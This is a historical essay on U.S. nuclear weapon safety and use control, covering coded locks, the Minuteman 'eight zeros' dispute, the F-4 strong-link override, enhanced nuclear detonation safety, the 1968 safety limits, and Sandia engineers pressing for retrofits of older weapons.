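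The readiness argument against such a switch was fairly weak. A bomber had hours to fly, and under the plan General White described in 1958 it would turn back unless it received a further order. The message carrying that order could also include the code. SAC might still have worried that an improvised relay would pass on the order but garble the code. It could also point to the consent switch, which already required a second crew member's agreement. That switch was a decent safeguard against one unstable person, but it could not stop two crew members acting together.

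The Navy waited about 20 years longer to adopt coded locks, and it had a better case for waiting. The Naval Submarine League's *On Crimson Tide*, a letter in a submariners' journal, explains that the locks were first used on bombs carried by allied aircraft. American missile submarines were not operated by foreign crews, thieves could hardly reach them at sea, and getting messages to them was difficult. A launch also required several keys and most of the crew, so one disturbed officer could not carry it out alone.

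These procedures offered much less protection if the whole crew wrongly believed war had begun. The crew members would then help each other launch, and only the lack of a code from outside would stop them.

In the early 1990s the secretary of defense, Richard Cheney, set up an outside committee under the diplomat Jeane Kirkpatrick to review protection against unauthorized use of nuclear weapons and consider coded control for those at sea. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Secretary of Defense Press Release* (1994) announced a recommendation that all nuclear weapon systems, "including submarines", have coded control by 1997. In its *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, dates the submarine work's completion to 1996 or 1997, some 35 years after Kennedy signed his memorandum.

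By then the readiness argument was much weaker. According to NTI, the committee thought the threat of a massive surprise attack had virtually disappeared, and American bombers no longer stood daily alert. If the Navy's objection was really about readiness, it should have softened at about this time, and the locks did arrive. But the push for them came from outside the Navy, which may have been overruled without changing its mind.

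The committee also studied devices that would destroy a missile after launch. NTI found little public information about what the committee recommended or what the Pentagon did. Because the reasons remain secret, an outsider cannot tell whether the Pentagon was refusing another safeguard or had sensibly judged that such a device would give an enemy a way to disarm American missiles in flight.

### Eight zeros

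The Minuteman is a land-based intercontinental missile that SAC first deployed in 1962 and built up to a force of 1,000. Crews controlled the missiles from underground launch centers, where a safety rule required two qualified people to watch each other. To fire a missile, they first had to "enable" it, unlocking it so that it would accept a launch command, and then turn their keys.

Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that the Strategic Air Command (SAC) had "quietly decided to set the 'locks' to all zeros" on Minuteman missiles to get around the safeguard. The launch checklist required crews to confirm that nobody had dialed in any other digit. According to Blair, SAC worried much less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock interfering with a real order. Former defense secretary Robert McNamara remembered personally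 seeing to it that the Minuteman had locks. When Blair told him about the zeros, McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

The House Armed Services Committee later asked whether this was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* reports the military's answer that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM [Minuteman] ICBM". Blair (2015) quotes the denial slightly differently, as "has never been used to enable or launch a MM ICBM".

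In his rebuttal Blair restated the claim more exactly. Until 1977, he wrote, a panel in the launch center had to show eight zeros before the crew turned their keys, and the missiles would not accept a launch command otherwise. His evidence came largely from the Air Force's own documents:

- An unclassified Minuteman manual, in the version effective from June 1973, says that the panel's code switches "will be set at 00000000" under normal conditions.
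- The launch checklist in that manual tells a crew member to turn the enable switch, but has no step for entering a code.
- The March 1978 manual has such a step. Blair says it is the first in a series going back to 1962 to mention unlock codes.
- SAC's official history for 1977 describes a program called Rivet Save, which replaced the panels. The new ones could enable a missile only after the crew received an unlock code in the message ordering the launch.

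The denial and the documents may both be accurate. The Air Force may have meant that no crew had ever enabled a missile for war with the switches at zero. That is probably true, but only because no president has ordered a Minuteman attack. Or it may have meant that the zeros were not the code. The 1973 manual gives this reading some support, because it describes the enable switch as making a "secure code" available to the panel that sent the command. The missile may therefore have received a code stored in the equipment, with the zeros only the switches' normal position.

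In that case the Air Force was right about the digits, but Blair was right that the lock did not protect against the crew, because they could send the code by turning a switch, whatever its digits were. The strongest evidence that the launch centers had this capability is SAC's history, which explains that the command needed to end the launch center's "independent launch capability" by "removing the launch enable code" from it.

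Some of Blair's account remains unproved. The passages he quotes do not show that a missile would have rejected any other setting of the switches, or why SAC chose the arrangement, so the claim that it meant to defeat a safeguard depends mainly on his word. It is also unclear who had ordered a working lock. McNamara remembered wanting one, but Kennedy's 1962 order did not cover missiles in the American Midwest, and Nextgov reports Blair's charge as a violation of the order's spirit. If McNamara gave the order, SAC disobeyed it while appearing to comply. Otherwise, SAC left a safeguard switched off but was not insubordinate.

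Soon after Blair's first essay, the computer security researcher Steven Bellovin (2004) raised a different objection in *Re*, a message to a cryptography mailing list. He argued that Blair had confused two kinds of lock. A permissive action link is part of the weapon, while the Minuteman panel controlled the launch vehicle. The distinction is correct, but it matters much less for the crew, who controlled the whole missile, than it would for a thief who had removed the warhead. Bellovin also wrote that permissive action links had nothing to do with American launch officers. That goes too far, since Wiesner's 1962 list of objectives included preventing unauthorized use by American forces.

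The new panels were part of Rivet Save, which Blair says arose because SAC wanted fewer launch crews to save money. The remaining crews would be on duty more often, so SAC decided to let one member sleep during a shift. That meant relaxing the two-person rule, and SAC needed hardware to make up for it. The program was not a response to Blair's own campaign, although he had been pressing the Air Force since he left it in 1974, and Bellovin thought officials had reacted swiftly to a 1977 article Blair co-wrote on terrorist threats to nuclear programs.

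By his account, crews had been sleeping on duty all along, and the Air Force had ignored it. If so, the rule that supposedly made a lock unnecessary was already much weaker in practice than on paper. SAC fixed the lock only when doing so would save money.

### The bomb on the F-4

The B61-5, which entered production in late 1977, was the first nuclear weapon with most of the modern safety, security and control features. One of its two main safety components would close only on receiving a unique signal, a distinctive pattern that stray electricity is very unlikely to produce. The F-4, an aging fighter-bomber that was among the aircraft meant to carry the bomb, lacked the equipment to send that signal in flight.

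The Air Force had planned for this by requiring Sandia to add a switch to the bomb that would override the component. The proposed safety rules for the F-4 then called for crews to set the switch to override when they loaded the bomb and leave it there while the aircraft was on alert.

Sandia objected in a letter of 23 December 1977 that the override bypassed the component protecting the bomb from electrical faults in the aircraft, and that there was no compelling operational need for it. F-4s had had at least five stray-voltage incidents in the previous four years, one of which operated a safety component in a bomb. If each of the bomb's two safety components independently failed once in 1,000 such faults, bypassing one would make a failure of the whole system 1,000 times more likely.

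Stevens's alternative was for the loading crew to give the unique signal when they entered the code for the bomb's lock. They had to enter the code anyway, and he understood that they would do so as late as practicable. Both safety components would then protect the bomb for almost all of its time on alert. If an aircraft stood alert for 30 days and the crew gave the signal ten minutes before takeoff, the bomb would have full protection for 99.98 percent of that time, compared with none under the Air Force's rules.

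The Air Force could reply that an extra task during a scramble gives crews one more thing to get wrong. In 1978 a civilian review team visited an air base in West Germany to find out whether crews had time for it. The team included Leon Smith, who had helped to introduce the first coded locks. He concluded that crews did not need to override the component at loading to meet the Air Force's timeline, and that it was better to do so at the last opportunity before takeoff. Smith was Stevens's boss and hardly neutral, but he was judging the rules by the military's own standard of readiness.

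The team nevertheless recommended approving them. The Department of Energy's military applications office had already taken offense at Sandia's letter and told the laboratory to send its comments through a field office. That field office had approved interim rules without consulting the laboratory. Stevens is certain that the F-4's approaching retirement from this role also discouraged his side from taking the dispute higher. So the bombs stood alert with one of their two main safety components bypassed.

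### Checking whether a safeguard is in use

An overseer cannot tell whether a safeguard works by asking only whether it is installed. An inspector who asked whether Minuteman launch centers had an enable panel would have been told yes in both 1973 and 1978. A better question was whether a crew could launch using only what was in the room. The unclassified manual, which a congressional aide could have read, came close to answering it.

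According to Blair, the Air Force's reply to Congress included a picture of the newer panel and described the code procedure as in place during the 1970s, but did not mention that both were introduced in 1977. Such pictures can mislead overseers unless they know when each device entered service and what crews used before it.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Minot Airmen Update ICBM Launch Codes* describes how airmen change Minuteman codes today. They have to visit the launch sites, and the process requires extra guards and can take up to 20 hours. A service that really changes its codes will therefore have travel orders and overtime records, which are harder to fake than a description of a device.

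Safety modifications need similar records. Stevens knew of no procedure for checking that the services fitted them to weapons on time. A missing modification would come to light at the next operational safety review, usually years later. The two Goldsboro bombs were flying without a modification that had existed for a year. A monthly count of deployed weapons that still lacked it would have shown how many others there were, and somebody would have had to decide whether to keep flying them.

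Visits to bases also help, although by 1968 the civilian agency had almost stopped asking for them before approving safety rules. Stevens fought to keep the option, which allowed a team to go to West Germany ten years later. But that team was reviewing rules for a bomb with an override switch that the Air Force had put in the requirements years earlier. Objecting would have been easiest then, while Sandia was still designing the bomb and the Air Force could still have considered new wiring for the F-4.

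## Strong links, weak links and the slow retrofit of older warheads

The component that the Air Force bypassed on its F-4s was a strong link, part of an approach called enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS), which Sandia had worked out by 1972. ENDS is meant to make a weapon fail safely in a crash or fire, even in a kind of accident that nobody foresaw. It entered the stockpile in 1977 with the B61-5 bomb, but at the start of 1990 only 52 percent of American nuclear weapons had it. The House Armed Services Committee's panel found that the rest did not meet safety criteria the Pentagon had issued in 1968.

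### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

ENDS isolates the parts essential to a nuclear detonation inside a barrier that keeps out electricity and other energy. Plummer and Greenwood (1998) point out in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* that a perfect barrier would make the weapon perfectly safe but useless. The barrier therefore has small openings, and strong links cover them.

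Incompatibility means that a strong link lets energy through only in response to a complex pattern that an accident is very unlikely to produce. The arm/safe switches at Goldsboro, by contrast, needed only ordinary direct current. Designers also avoid common kinds of power. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) gives the example of 440-volt, three-phase current, which is a bad choice because it is a common commercial supply.

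According to Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a strong link locks itself permanently in the safe position if it receives any pattern other than the unique signal. This helps prevent a detonation in a burning aircraft, but if faulty equipment garbled the signal during an authorized attack, the weapon would be a dud.

A weapon normally has two strong links in series, one responding to a signal from the operator and the other to the motion of a real flight. The signal is needed to show that a person intended to use the bomb, because an accidental drop can reproduce the motion, as it did at Goldsboro.

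The third principle, inoperability, is needed because any barrier will melt or rupture if the accident is bad enough. Designers therefore choose a weak link, a part that the weapon needs in order to fire, and make it fail early and permanently. The weak link is often the capacitor that stores the electrical charge for the detonators.

### A fire, step by step

Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, illustrates the idea with a weak link that fails at 300°F and a strong link that fails at 1,100°F. If both parts heat up together, the fire goes through three stages:

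| Temperature | Strong link | Weak link | Could the weapon fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 300°F | Keeps energy out | Still works | No, because no energy reaches the firing parts |
| 300°F to 1,100°F | Keeps energy out | Permanently dead | No, for two separate reasons |
| Above 1,100°F | May let energy in | Permanently dead | No, because a part it needs has gone |

The danger is a weapon that can still fire after losing its isolation, which cannot happen if the weak link fails before the isolation does. Wolfgang calls this the "thermal race" and compares it to putting an ice cream bar and a steel combination lock in the same fire.

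The designer therefore doesn't have to predict how hot a fire will get or how long it will last, because any fire that heats both parts to 1,100°F must first heat them past 300°F. Donnell uses the term "assured safety" for a design that is safe in any accident, including one nobody had thought of.

The designer needs to know that the two parts will heat up together. If fire heats one side of a bomb, a strong link there might reach 1,100°F while a weak link on the far side is still below 300°F. Ideally the two sit side by side. Plummer and Greenwood concede that in the first generation of these devices they were not always close enough, so a local hot spot could ruin the strong link before the weak link failed. Engineers have to establish the order of failure for each weapon, but this is a far smaller job than listing every possible accident.

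On 8 December 1964, during an alert exercise at Bunker Hill Air Force Base in Indiana, the jet blast from the aircraft ahead helped push a taxiing B-58 off an icy taxiway. The bomber hit a concrete manhole box and caught fire with five nuclear bombs aboard, and parts of the bombs burned. Wolfgang notes that the designers had not planned for extreme cold together with intense heat.

The weak link does not help in every accident. Suppose a truck carrying a warhead crashes and brings a power line down on it. Nothing gets hot, so the weak link survives and the warhead could still fire. The two strong links then have to keep the current out alone. If the truck's fuel later catches fire, the strong links may eventually fail, but by then the weak link should already have failed and disabled the warhead.

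### The limits set in 1968

Carl Walske's letter of 14 March 1968 set limits on the chance that malfunctioning components would cause a premature nuclear detonation. They apply to a bomb or warhead that has received no input signals except specified ones, such as those for monitoring. Before the weapon receives its prearm signal, which has to come before final arming and firing, or before launch, the probability must not exceed:

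- one in a billion (1 in 10⁹) per weapon lifetime, in the normal storage and operational environments that planners have described for it;
- one in a million (1 in 10⁶) per exposure or accident, in the abnormal environments they have described.

A looser limit of one in 10,000 applied to warheads between launch and the final arming signal.

The letter distinguished normal environments, which planners expect and the weapon must survive with its reliability intact, from abnormal ones, in which it must remain safe but is not expected to remain fully reliable. This distinction bears on the claim that a safety device adds delay or a chance of failure. A weak link that disables a bomb in a fire removes no reliability that the military still required, so it reduces readiness only if it also fails in a normal environment.

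The second limit also assumes that the accident has already happened. Weaver explains that some agencies had been factoring in the chance of the accident, the same kind of multiplication that had undermined the early one-point safety limit. Walske's wording ruled this out here too, so the services could no longer justify a weapon on the grounds that accidents were rare.

R. N. Brodie's 1987 history of the safety program, as summarized by the National Security Archive, gives the limit as a yearly risk of one in a million for an arsenal of 10,000 weapons or more, in either kind of environment. This roughly agrees with the limits of one in a million per accident and one in a billion per weapon, though it looks much stricter than the first and much looser than the second.

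Walske had worried that the usual requirement, "one in a million," was unclear about what was being counted. If it meant each weapon, 10,000 weapons would together carry a risk of about one in 100, which he thought politically unacceptable. At one in a billion per weapon under normal conditions, the total is one in 100,000 over the weapons' lifetimes, or one in two million a year if they last 20 years.

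The risk from accidents depends more on the number of accidents than on the number of weapons. The official list has 32 accidents in about 30 years, or roughly one a year, so if each carries a risk of one in a million, the annual risk is about the same. The two figures match only approximately because one accident can involve several weapons. The bombers that crashed at Palomares and Thule carried four bombs each, and counting every bomb as a separate exposure would make the risk of those accidents four times as high.

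If a weapon missed the standard and had a one in 1,000 chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident, one accident a year would mean a yearly risk of one in 1,000. The services could lower that risk by having fewer accidents, as they probably did when airborne alert ended in 1968. With one accident every ten years, the yearly risk would be one in 10,000, still 100 times Brodie's figure.

### Why Sandia stopped trying to predict accidents

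Nobody could show that the existing weapons met these limits. In 1968 Jack Howard, a Sandia vice president, set up a group to assess safety independently of the weapon designers, and Stan Spray led its study of abnormal environments. Analysts usually listed the ways an accident could set off a weapon, gave each step a probability and combined the probabilities. According to Plummer and Greenwood, the computer models became elaborate but relied on some assumptions that had no technical basis. Engineers assumed, for example, that soldered joints would melt in a fire and break the circuit, or that a short circuit to ground would turn the weapon into a dud.

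Spray's colleagues burned, crushed and shorted the hardware to see how it would behave in an accident. Circuit boards melted and formed new connections. Wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and impact or stray current could force switches closed. A short to ground sometimes only spread the damage. Plummer and Greenwood describe the old mistake as expecting the accident to create a safety device from "charred insulation or melted solder".

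An error of this kind can matter more than the rest of the calculation. Suppose an analyst assumes a joint will fail to break the circuit in one fire out of 1,000, but it actually fails in half of them. If the weapon's safety depends on that joint, the calculated risk is 500 times too low, even if everything else in the analysis is correct.

Accidents were too rare and too varied to supply better numbers, and testing could not supply them either. To be 95 percent confident that a device fails less than once in a million times, engineers would have to test it about three million times without a failure. For one in 1,000, they need about 3,000 tests without a failure. ENDS therefore uses two strong links, each meant to fail no more than once in 1,000 accidents, and engineers multiply the two figures to get one in a million. In normal conditions, a third safety switch, also rated at one in 1,000,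 brings the combined figure to one in a billion.

Sandia still used probabilities, but it stopped trying to estimate how every accident would unfold and concentrated on a few parts whose behavior it could design and test. This approach is better, but it depends on the strong links failing independently. If an accident that defeated the first had a one in 20 chance of defeating the second as well, both would fail in one accident out of 20,000, which is 50 times the limit. The two links therefore use different mechanisms and signals. The House committee's panel liked ENDS and considered it well suited to this kind of analysis, but thought it physically impossible to confirm such small risks for every contingency.

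### The retrofit record

New weapons could have ENDS from the start, but the older ones were a problem. In November 1974, Sandia formally questioned the safety of bombs and missiles on alert aircraft. The main response, approved in May 1975, was a joint study of the entire stockpile by the Defense Department and the Energy Research and Development Administration. Each service and the civilian agency set up a technical working group. The groups rated how each weapon's hardware would respond to an accident and set repair priorities according to how severe and likely the possible accidents were.

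Stevens regarded the official response to Sandia's concerns as "mostly delaying actions", according to the National Security Archive. A study that asks for more detail can delay action, but this one also found that, for certain abnormal environments, the reviewers could not predict the point at which any of the weapons might produce a nuclear detonation, or even show analytically how unsafe a weapon was.

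Senior officials concluded that, since no accidental detonation had occurred, it was acceptable to do more studies and let safety improve as better weapons came in, although the evidence could have supported replacing the whole stockpile. Sandia's experts found this "laissez-faire" approach disturbing and prepared their own recommendations on which weapons to retire or modify. Stevens dates the laboratory's Stockpile Initiative to the fall of 1977.

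Sandia's studies identified four weapons that needed "time urgent" attention: the B28 and B53 bombs, the Genie air-to-air rocket and the Nike Hercules air defense missile. The Defense Department accepted the recommendations in principle in 1979. The resulting changes had made the stockpile safer by the time of Brodie's history, but the National Security Archive reports that the same four weapons were still a concern.

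In 1985 a presidential task group under William Clark reviewed the management of the weapons program. It noted that the government had known since 1973 of technical means to improve the stockpile's safety, and found it "distressing" that modifications had not begun until 1984. Most of the safety improvement before 1984 must have come from new weapons replacing old ones.

The share of U.S. nuclear weapons with enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS) rose from zero in early 1977 to 52 percent at the start of 1990, or about four percentage points a year. At that rate, the whole stockpile would not have had ENDS until about 2001. When the Cold War ended, the United States retired many old weapons but also canceled the new ones that were meant to be safer. In 1998 Plummer and Greenwood wrote that the oldest weapons in the remaining stockpile still had no strong links that responded to a unique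 signal.

Most of the later work took place during overhauls. Sandia Lab News' *Stronglinks* reports that production of the W76-1, a refurbished warhead for the Navy's Trident missile, began in 2006, and that its firing system has two strong links. Programs for the Navy's W88 and the Air Force's B61 were to include strong links too. In 2012 Wolfgang, who worked on the W76-1, wrote that all modern American weapon systems followed ENDS principles. At a workshop that December, most of the specialists were not greatly worried about the safety of existing warheads, and one said it was "not something I lose sleep over".

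### Reasons for the delay

Concern about readiness explains some of the delay. Weaver lists the supposed conflict between safety and reliability as one of the two main obstacles to nuclear safety, and writes that in the 1970s and 1980s urgent improvements routinely took years or even decades to win military approval and funding. The concern about reliability had some basis. The W76-1's electrical strong link has about 250 pieces, and Marcus Craig, who managed the work at Sandia, agreed that more parts mean more chances for failure.

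The services accepted strong links in new weapons from 1977 on. New weapons were the obvious place to refuse the devices, which suggests that the services did not think they would ruin a weapon's reliability. The Air Force did bypass a strong link on the F-4, but because of the aircraft's old wiring and the time available to its crews.

Retrofitting itself also reduces readiness, because a bomb in a workshop cannot stand alert. If a service modifies 1,000 bombs over four years and each is away for two months, an average of about 42 bombs, or 4 percent of the force, are unavailable at any time. That is far more than the one in 1,000 that an unreliable switch might disable, though the loss is temporary and spare bombs could cover some of it. A commander could reasonably ask for a slower program on these grounds, but they seem a weaker justification for waiting until 1984 to start.

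Money and planned replacement explain more of the delay. According to the House committee's panel, the stockpile improvement program had a limited budget and gave priority to producing new weapons. James Wade, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, had set out this policy in a letter. Many old weapons stayed in service because their replacements were supposed to be coming. Weaver adds that the laboratories were as reluctant as the Pentagon to undertake drastic, expensive retrofits.

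Buying new weapons instead of retrofitting old ones made some sense, because the new weapons came with ENDS. If a retrofit takes three years and a replacement will arrive in five, the retrofit gains only two years of better protection. But if the replacement slips to year 15, the retrofit would have gained 12. An official who reviews the choice every few years may always find a replacement that is nearly ready, and so never have a good reason to modify the old weapon.

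The panel called ENDS "relatively simple and inexpensive" and saw no technical reason to delay fitting it throughout the stockpile. That is probably too strong for some of the oldest weapons. Plummer and Greenwood, who worked on the hardware, explained that the firing systems in these weapons had no space for strong links, and that engineers were trying to shrink other components to make room. Fitting ENDS to such weapons could therefore be expensive, even if it was cheap in a new design. Still, the government could have retired them or kept them off alert.

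Defense Secretary Richard Cheney took the short-range attack missile off alert bombers in June 1990, but this was only a partial solution. The panel warned that weapons in reserve would come back out in a crisis, when crews would handle them under great stress, and this missile was one of those it had in mind.

All of these reasons depended on a judgment that the danger was not urgent. The officials who let safety improve gradually relied on the fact that no accident had yet caused a nuclear explosion. This was very weak evidence that the weapons met the required standard, which limited the chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident to one in a million. Even if the chance had been 9 percent, some 90,000 times higher, there would have been about a 5 percent chance of getting through 32 accidents without a nuclear explosion. Several of those accidents also involved capsule weapons with no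 capsule inside, which could not have produced one.

The end of airborne alert gave the officials a better argument, because it left fewer occasions for an old design to fail. No accident scattered plutonium from an American weapon between 1968 and 1990. But bombers still stood on runways fueled, with their engines running and carrying weapons that lacked ENDS. In 1988 a review group under Gordon Moe told the Department of Energy that attention to safety "has waned". It judged that the potential for an accident would stay "unacceptably high" until the government resolved the problems safety specialists had raised.

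## Sandia National Laboratories as an advocate inside the weapons program

Many of the specialists whose complaints Gordon Moe wanted the government to settle in 1988 worked at Sandia, and they were often complaining about weapons Sandia had helped design. They were internal advocates, people who press an organization to change while working inside it. Unlike most whistleblowers, internal advocates stay within official channels. They keep their access to secret data and decision-makers, but they have to stay on speaking terms with those decision-makers.

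Bob Peurifoy was probably the most persistent of Sandia's safety advocates. He joined the laboratory in 1952, took charge of weapon development in 1973 and was a vice president from 1983 until he retired in 1991. William Stevens managed the nuclear safety department until 1985 and then returned as a consultant. Stan Spray, who worked for Stevens, led the group that burned and crushed weapon parts. Most of this account comes from Stevens, who took part in the disputes and is harsh about his opponents. The National Security Archive values his history but notes that a complete one would need the perspectives of the Pentagon, the military commands and the civilian agency's headquarters.

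### Staying longer than the generals

Sandia's main advantage was its long-serving staff. Officers and political appointees usually moved on after a few years, while a Sandia engineer could expect to spend a whole career on one weapon after another. If an old bomb had a flaw, its designer probably still worked there, and Stevens recalls a joke that "you just couldn't bury your past mistakes deep enough".

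Sandia received its money through the civilian agency, so a general who disliked a briefing could not simply cut the laboratory's budget. The agency also shared responsibility for the weapons' safety after the military took custody of them.

That arrangement gave Sandia a stake in the argument. In 1975 the government reviewed whether to move the weapons program to the Pentagon, and Peurifoy thought safety and control would decide the question. Stevens and Marv Gustavson of Livermore wrote a paper on what became known as "dual-agency judgment", and Stevens believes the idea was the telling argument for leaving the program where it was. A Pentagon official could reasonably suspect that a laboratory whose independence rested partly on safety had a motive to find safety problems. The problems could have been real regardless, but the suspicion may explain some of the hostility Sandia met.

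### Advisers without a vote

Each armed service had a group that reviewed the safety of its nuclear weapon systems. The civilian agency had a voting member, while Sandia usually sent only a technical adviser. The adviser could try to persuade a member to file a minority opinion. Members filed about 50 minority opinions between 1960 and 1975, and more than nine in ten came from the civilian agency's member.

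With Sandia's help, a lone dissenter could sometimes win. In 1970 a review team raised the possibility that a knowledgeable crew member could launch a Polaris missile without authorization. The Navy proposed some immediate measures, and the military members dropped their objection. Richard Shay, the Atomic Energy Commission's member, was the only one who kept objecting, and Sandia engineers helped him make the technical case. Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, eventually heard their case, and the Navy had to make changes costing millions of dollars.

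Walske also settled a dispute over a new antiballistic missile system in 1972. On the advice of Sandia's Don Lewis, the Army's safety group had unanimously found that the Army's equipment would not reliably prevent a nuclear detonation in an accident. The project office appealed. Its analysts had used a looser limit than Walske's one in a million, and he asked whether they could support even that looser limit. Nobody answered until Stevens said the figure might hold in normal conditions, but the hardware would be unpredictable in an accident. Walske ordered a separate assessment, in which Jack Hickman of Sandia found that a single electrical fault could launch one of the missiles. The Army corrected what it could and changed its procedures to cover the rest.

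Sandia was unusually lucky in that case that the judge was Walske, who had written the limit himself. The system was also more than a year from deployment, so nobody had to take a working weapon off alert.

In most disputes Sandia was arguing with the military, which Stevens calls the laboratory's "single ultimate customer". Joe Luger, the Army's safety officer in the late 1970s, openly opposed any civilian role once the military had custody of a weapon. He repeatedly withheld the Army's agreement to drafts that would have put the shared responsibility in writing. The two departments took about 13 years to negotiate the document.

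### "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety"

Tom Brumleve, a safety specialist at Sandia's Livermore branch, gave this title to a memorandum in the 1960s. He pointed out that Sandia had far more people assessing whether its weapons would work than whether they were safe. Sandia recalled the memorandum and kept one copy on file. Stevens, who reviewed it, thought the title was accusatory and expected Sandia's competitors and detractors to use it.

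Don Cotter, then a Sandia director, told Brumleve to support his views with specific cases. Brumleve wrote a longer report, but his department manager, Peurifoy, declined to approve its publication.

The complaint still led Jack Howard, a Sandia vice president, to send the report to selected readers and, in early 1968, to hold what Stevens believes was the laboratory's first management review of nuclear safety. Stevens got his department soon afterwards, with about half a dozen specialists to look for a new approach. Stevens remembers agreeing that they would either make weapons safer by orders of magnitude or go back to development work.

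Sandia was then seriously underrating the threat from accidents. When Walske issued his limits in March 1968, he wrote that he understood from informal talks with the commission and the laboratories that the limits would add nothing to the time or cost of developing weapons. That could be true only if the usual designs already met the limits. By early 1972, Spray had tested plastic-encased circuit boards, which could short-circuit as they charred. In Stevens's words, the tests had "shattered the image of order" in the designers' diagrams.

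Sandia had just finished developing a warhead with boards of this kind for the Walleye guided bomb. It urged the civilian agency to halt production and recall the five or so warheads already delivered, and then fixed them. Stevens counts this as at least the fifth time the weapons laboratories had acted on faults in their own designs. But these warheads had not yet reached the stockpile, and raising the same problem with bombs already on alert would be much more awkward.

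### The Fowler letter

By the end of 1973 Peurifoy had worked out what the new findings meant for existing weapons. He thought those carried by aircraft needed attention most urgently, and he wanted to put modern safety features into four types of older bomb. Glenn Fowler, the vice president he reported to, agreed and arranged a briefing for Sandia's top managers on 1 February 1974.

The reaction ranged from indifference to open opposition. Two other vice presidents, Tom Cook and Al Narath, argued that a retrofit would suggest that Sandia had been imperfect. They also said that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones and that the money would be better spent on research. Their view prevailed. Pentagon officials later made the same argument about replacement, so the military was not alone in using this excuse.

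Fowler and Peurifoy then went to Major General Ernest Graves, who ran the civilian agency's military applications office. He listened without committing himself, and they decided to put their concerns on record. On 15 November 1974 Fowler sent Graves a letter proposing a ten-year joint program to retire or modify seven types of air-delivered weapon and replace four others with safer ones already planned. In the meantime, Fowler wanted the secretary of defense to be told about the risk and quick reaction alert with these weapons to be restricted to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

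Sandia Laboratories said it started with aircraft because the bombs' arming switches had often been involved in incidents and aircraft carrying nuclear weapons had a history of accidents. Its review covered weapons from the Genie air-to-air rocket to the W69, the warhead of a missile that bombers carried on alert.

Besides new hardware, Fowler wanted interim measures to prevent accidents that had not happened. If the Pentagon accepted them, it would immediately have fewer weapons ready to use. Some Pentagon officials called his message the "Halloween letter" because it so shocked Don Cotter, who had left Sandia by then and held Walske's old job. Stevens saw the demands for more study as delay, though he praises the technical quality of the joint stockpile study of 1975–76.

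### The Burned Board briefings

Cotter and Graves visited Sandia to see the evidence. In a secluded test bay, Spray showed them weapon parts that had been burned or crushed in tests or real accidents. People called this the "Burned Board" briefing, after a charred circuit board. Stevens had heard that the two men reacted so angrily that their comments "defied reason".

The National Security Archive suggests that they saw the presentation as a challenge to the way they managed the stockpile. Cotter may also have taken it personally, since he had been a senior manager at Sandia when it was working on some of these weapons and had recalled one of Brumleve's memoranda. But he did care about safety. He had helped to bring in the first coded locks, and his committee approved the plan for the stockpile study within six months of the letter. His executive secretary, Dick Brodie, an Air Force colonel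 who later worked for Sandia, soon took steps to make insensitive explosive mandatory for the only new weapon in development.

By mid-1985 Sandia had given about 245 briefings with Spray's exhibit in ten and a half years, roughly one every two weeks. About 800 people from outside the laboratory had attended, including several service secretaries and a number of generals and admirals. By 1990 the total audience, including Sandia's own staff, was about 5,000. Because senior civilian and military officials had attended the briefings, ignorance is a poor explanation for the slow pace of repairs.

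Major General Howard Leaf, the inspector general of the Air Force, was one listener who did act. After briefings in 1980 and 1981, the Air Force changed its firefighting arrangements at SAC bases and its practice of starting B-52 engines on alert, which did not require modifying any warheads.

Leaf also asked Harold Smith, a scientific consultant to the Air Force, whether Sandia was right that a burned weapon would behave unpredictably. Smith thought its behavior was highly predictable. He expected short circuits to keep power away from the critical parts, making the weapon a dud, so he saw Sandia's finding as a reliability problem rather than a danger. Stevens calls this opinion "incredibly naive", but it was respectable, and in 1993 Smith took over the job Cotter had held.

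Smith may well have been right about most fires, but Walske's limit allowed almost no exceptions, and Spray's tests had already produced some.

Stevens thought that once designs met the agreed safety limit, the choice between them should depend on cost, size and weight, not on which was safer. His complaint about the old weapons was that nobody could show they met the limit.

### The W69 warhead

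The W69 armed the short-range attack missile (SRAM-A), which was still on alert bombers more than 13 years after Fowler's letter. The Pentagon planned to replace the missile with a newer one but could not finish until the late 1990s.

In February 1988 Peurifoy wrote to Troy Wade, the acting head of the Energy Department's weapons program. He proposed that the Nuclear Weapons Council, a new body that coordinated the Energy and Defense departments, come to Sandia for a briefing on older weapons. Wade did not reply. In March Irwin Welber, Sandia's president, raised the subject with Joseph Salgado, the undersecretary of energy. Salgado agreed that it was serious, said that both cabinet secretaries should have heard about it, and named Wade to deal with it. Wade and Robert Barker, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, then exchanged a series of letters that Stevens describes as evasive.

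Sandia's staff also tried to include the W69 in the annual surety report to the president for 1988, but junior officers working for Barker and Wade resisted. Early in 1989 Welber signed another letter, which had been drafted for the undersecretary. He wanted to stay on good terms with the office directly above Sandia, so he softened the wording and sent it to Wade instead, who did not answer that one either.

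Peurifoy had meanwhile asked Sandia's lawyers whether the laboratory had done enough to make its concerns known, and they decided that it had. They were probably right in a formal sense, but an engineer can warn every official he is supposed to warn without reaching anyone willing to act.

Luck helped Peurifoy on 26 April 1989. Senator John Glenn was in New Mexico campaigning for a colleague, Jeff Bingaman, and the two spent half a day at Sandia. Glenn became interested in Peurifoy's briefing and asked whether James Watkins, the new secretary of energy, had heard it. Glenn was about to see Watkins and said he would bring it up.

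The Energy Department then hired Gordon Moe to brief Watkins and Richard Cheney, the secretary of defense. Moe insisted that Peurifoy attend. Sandia's executive vice president at first refused to approve the trip, and Narath, who had succeeded Welber as president, wanted Peurifoy at a staff meeting that day. Narath eventually relented.

That autumn the Nuclear Weapons Council set up a safety committee, which commissioned a study of the W69. The Energy Department's member of an earlier safety group had already filed a minority opinion that the missile did not meet the standards. Barker, who wrote the new study's terms, required numerical estimates of the risk. Stevens objected that nobody could calculate the behavior of unpredictable hardware. Barker's demand was still reasonable, because an official weighing the loss of ready missiles against a danger needs some idea of how large the danger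 is.

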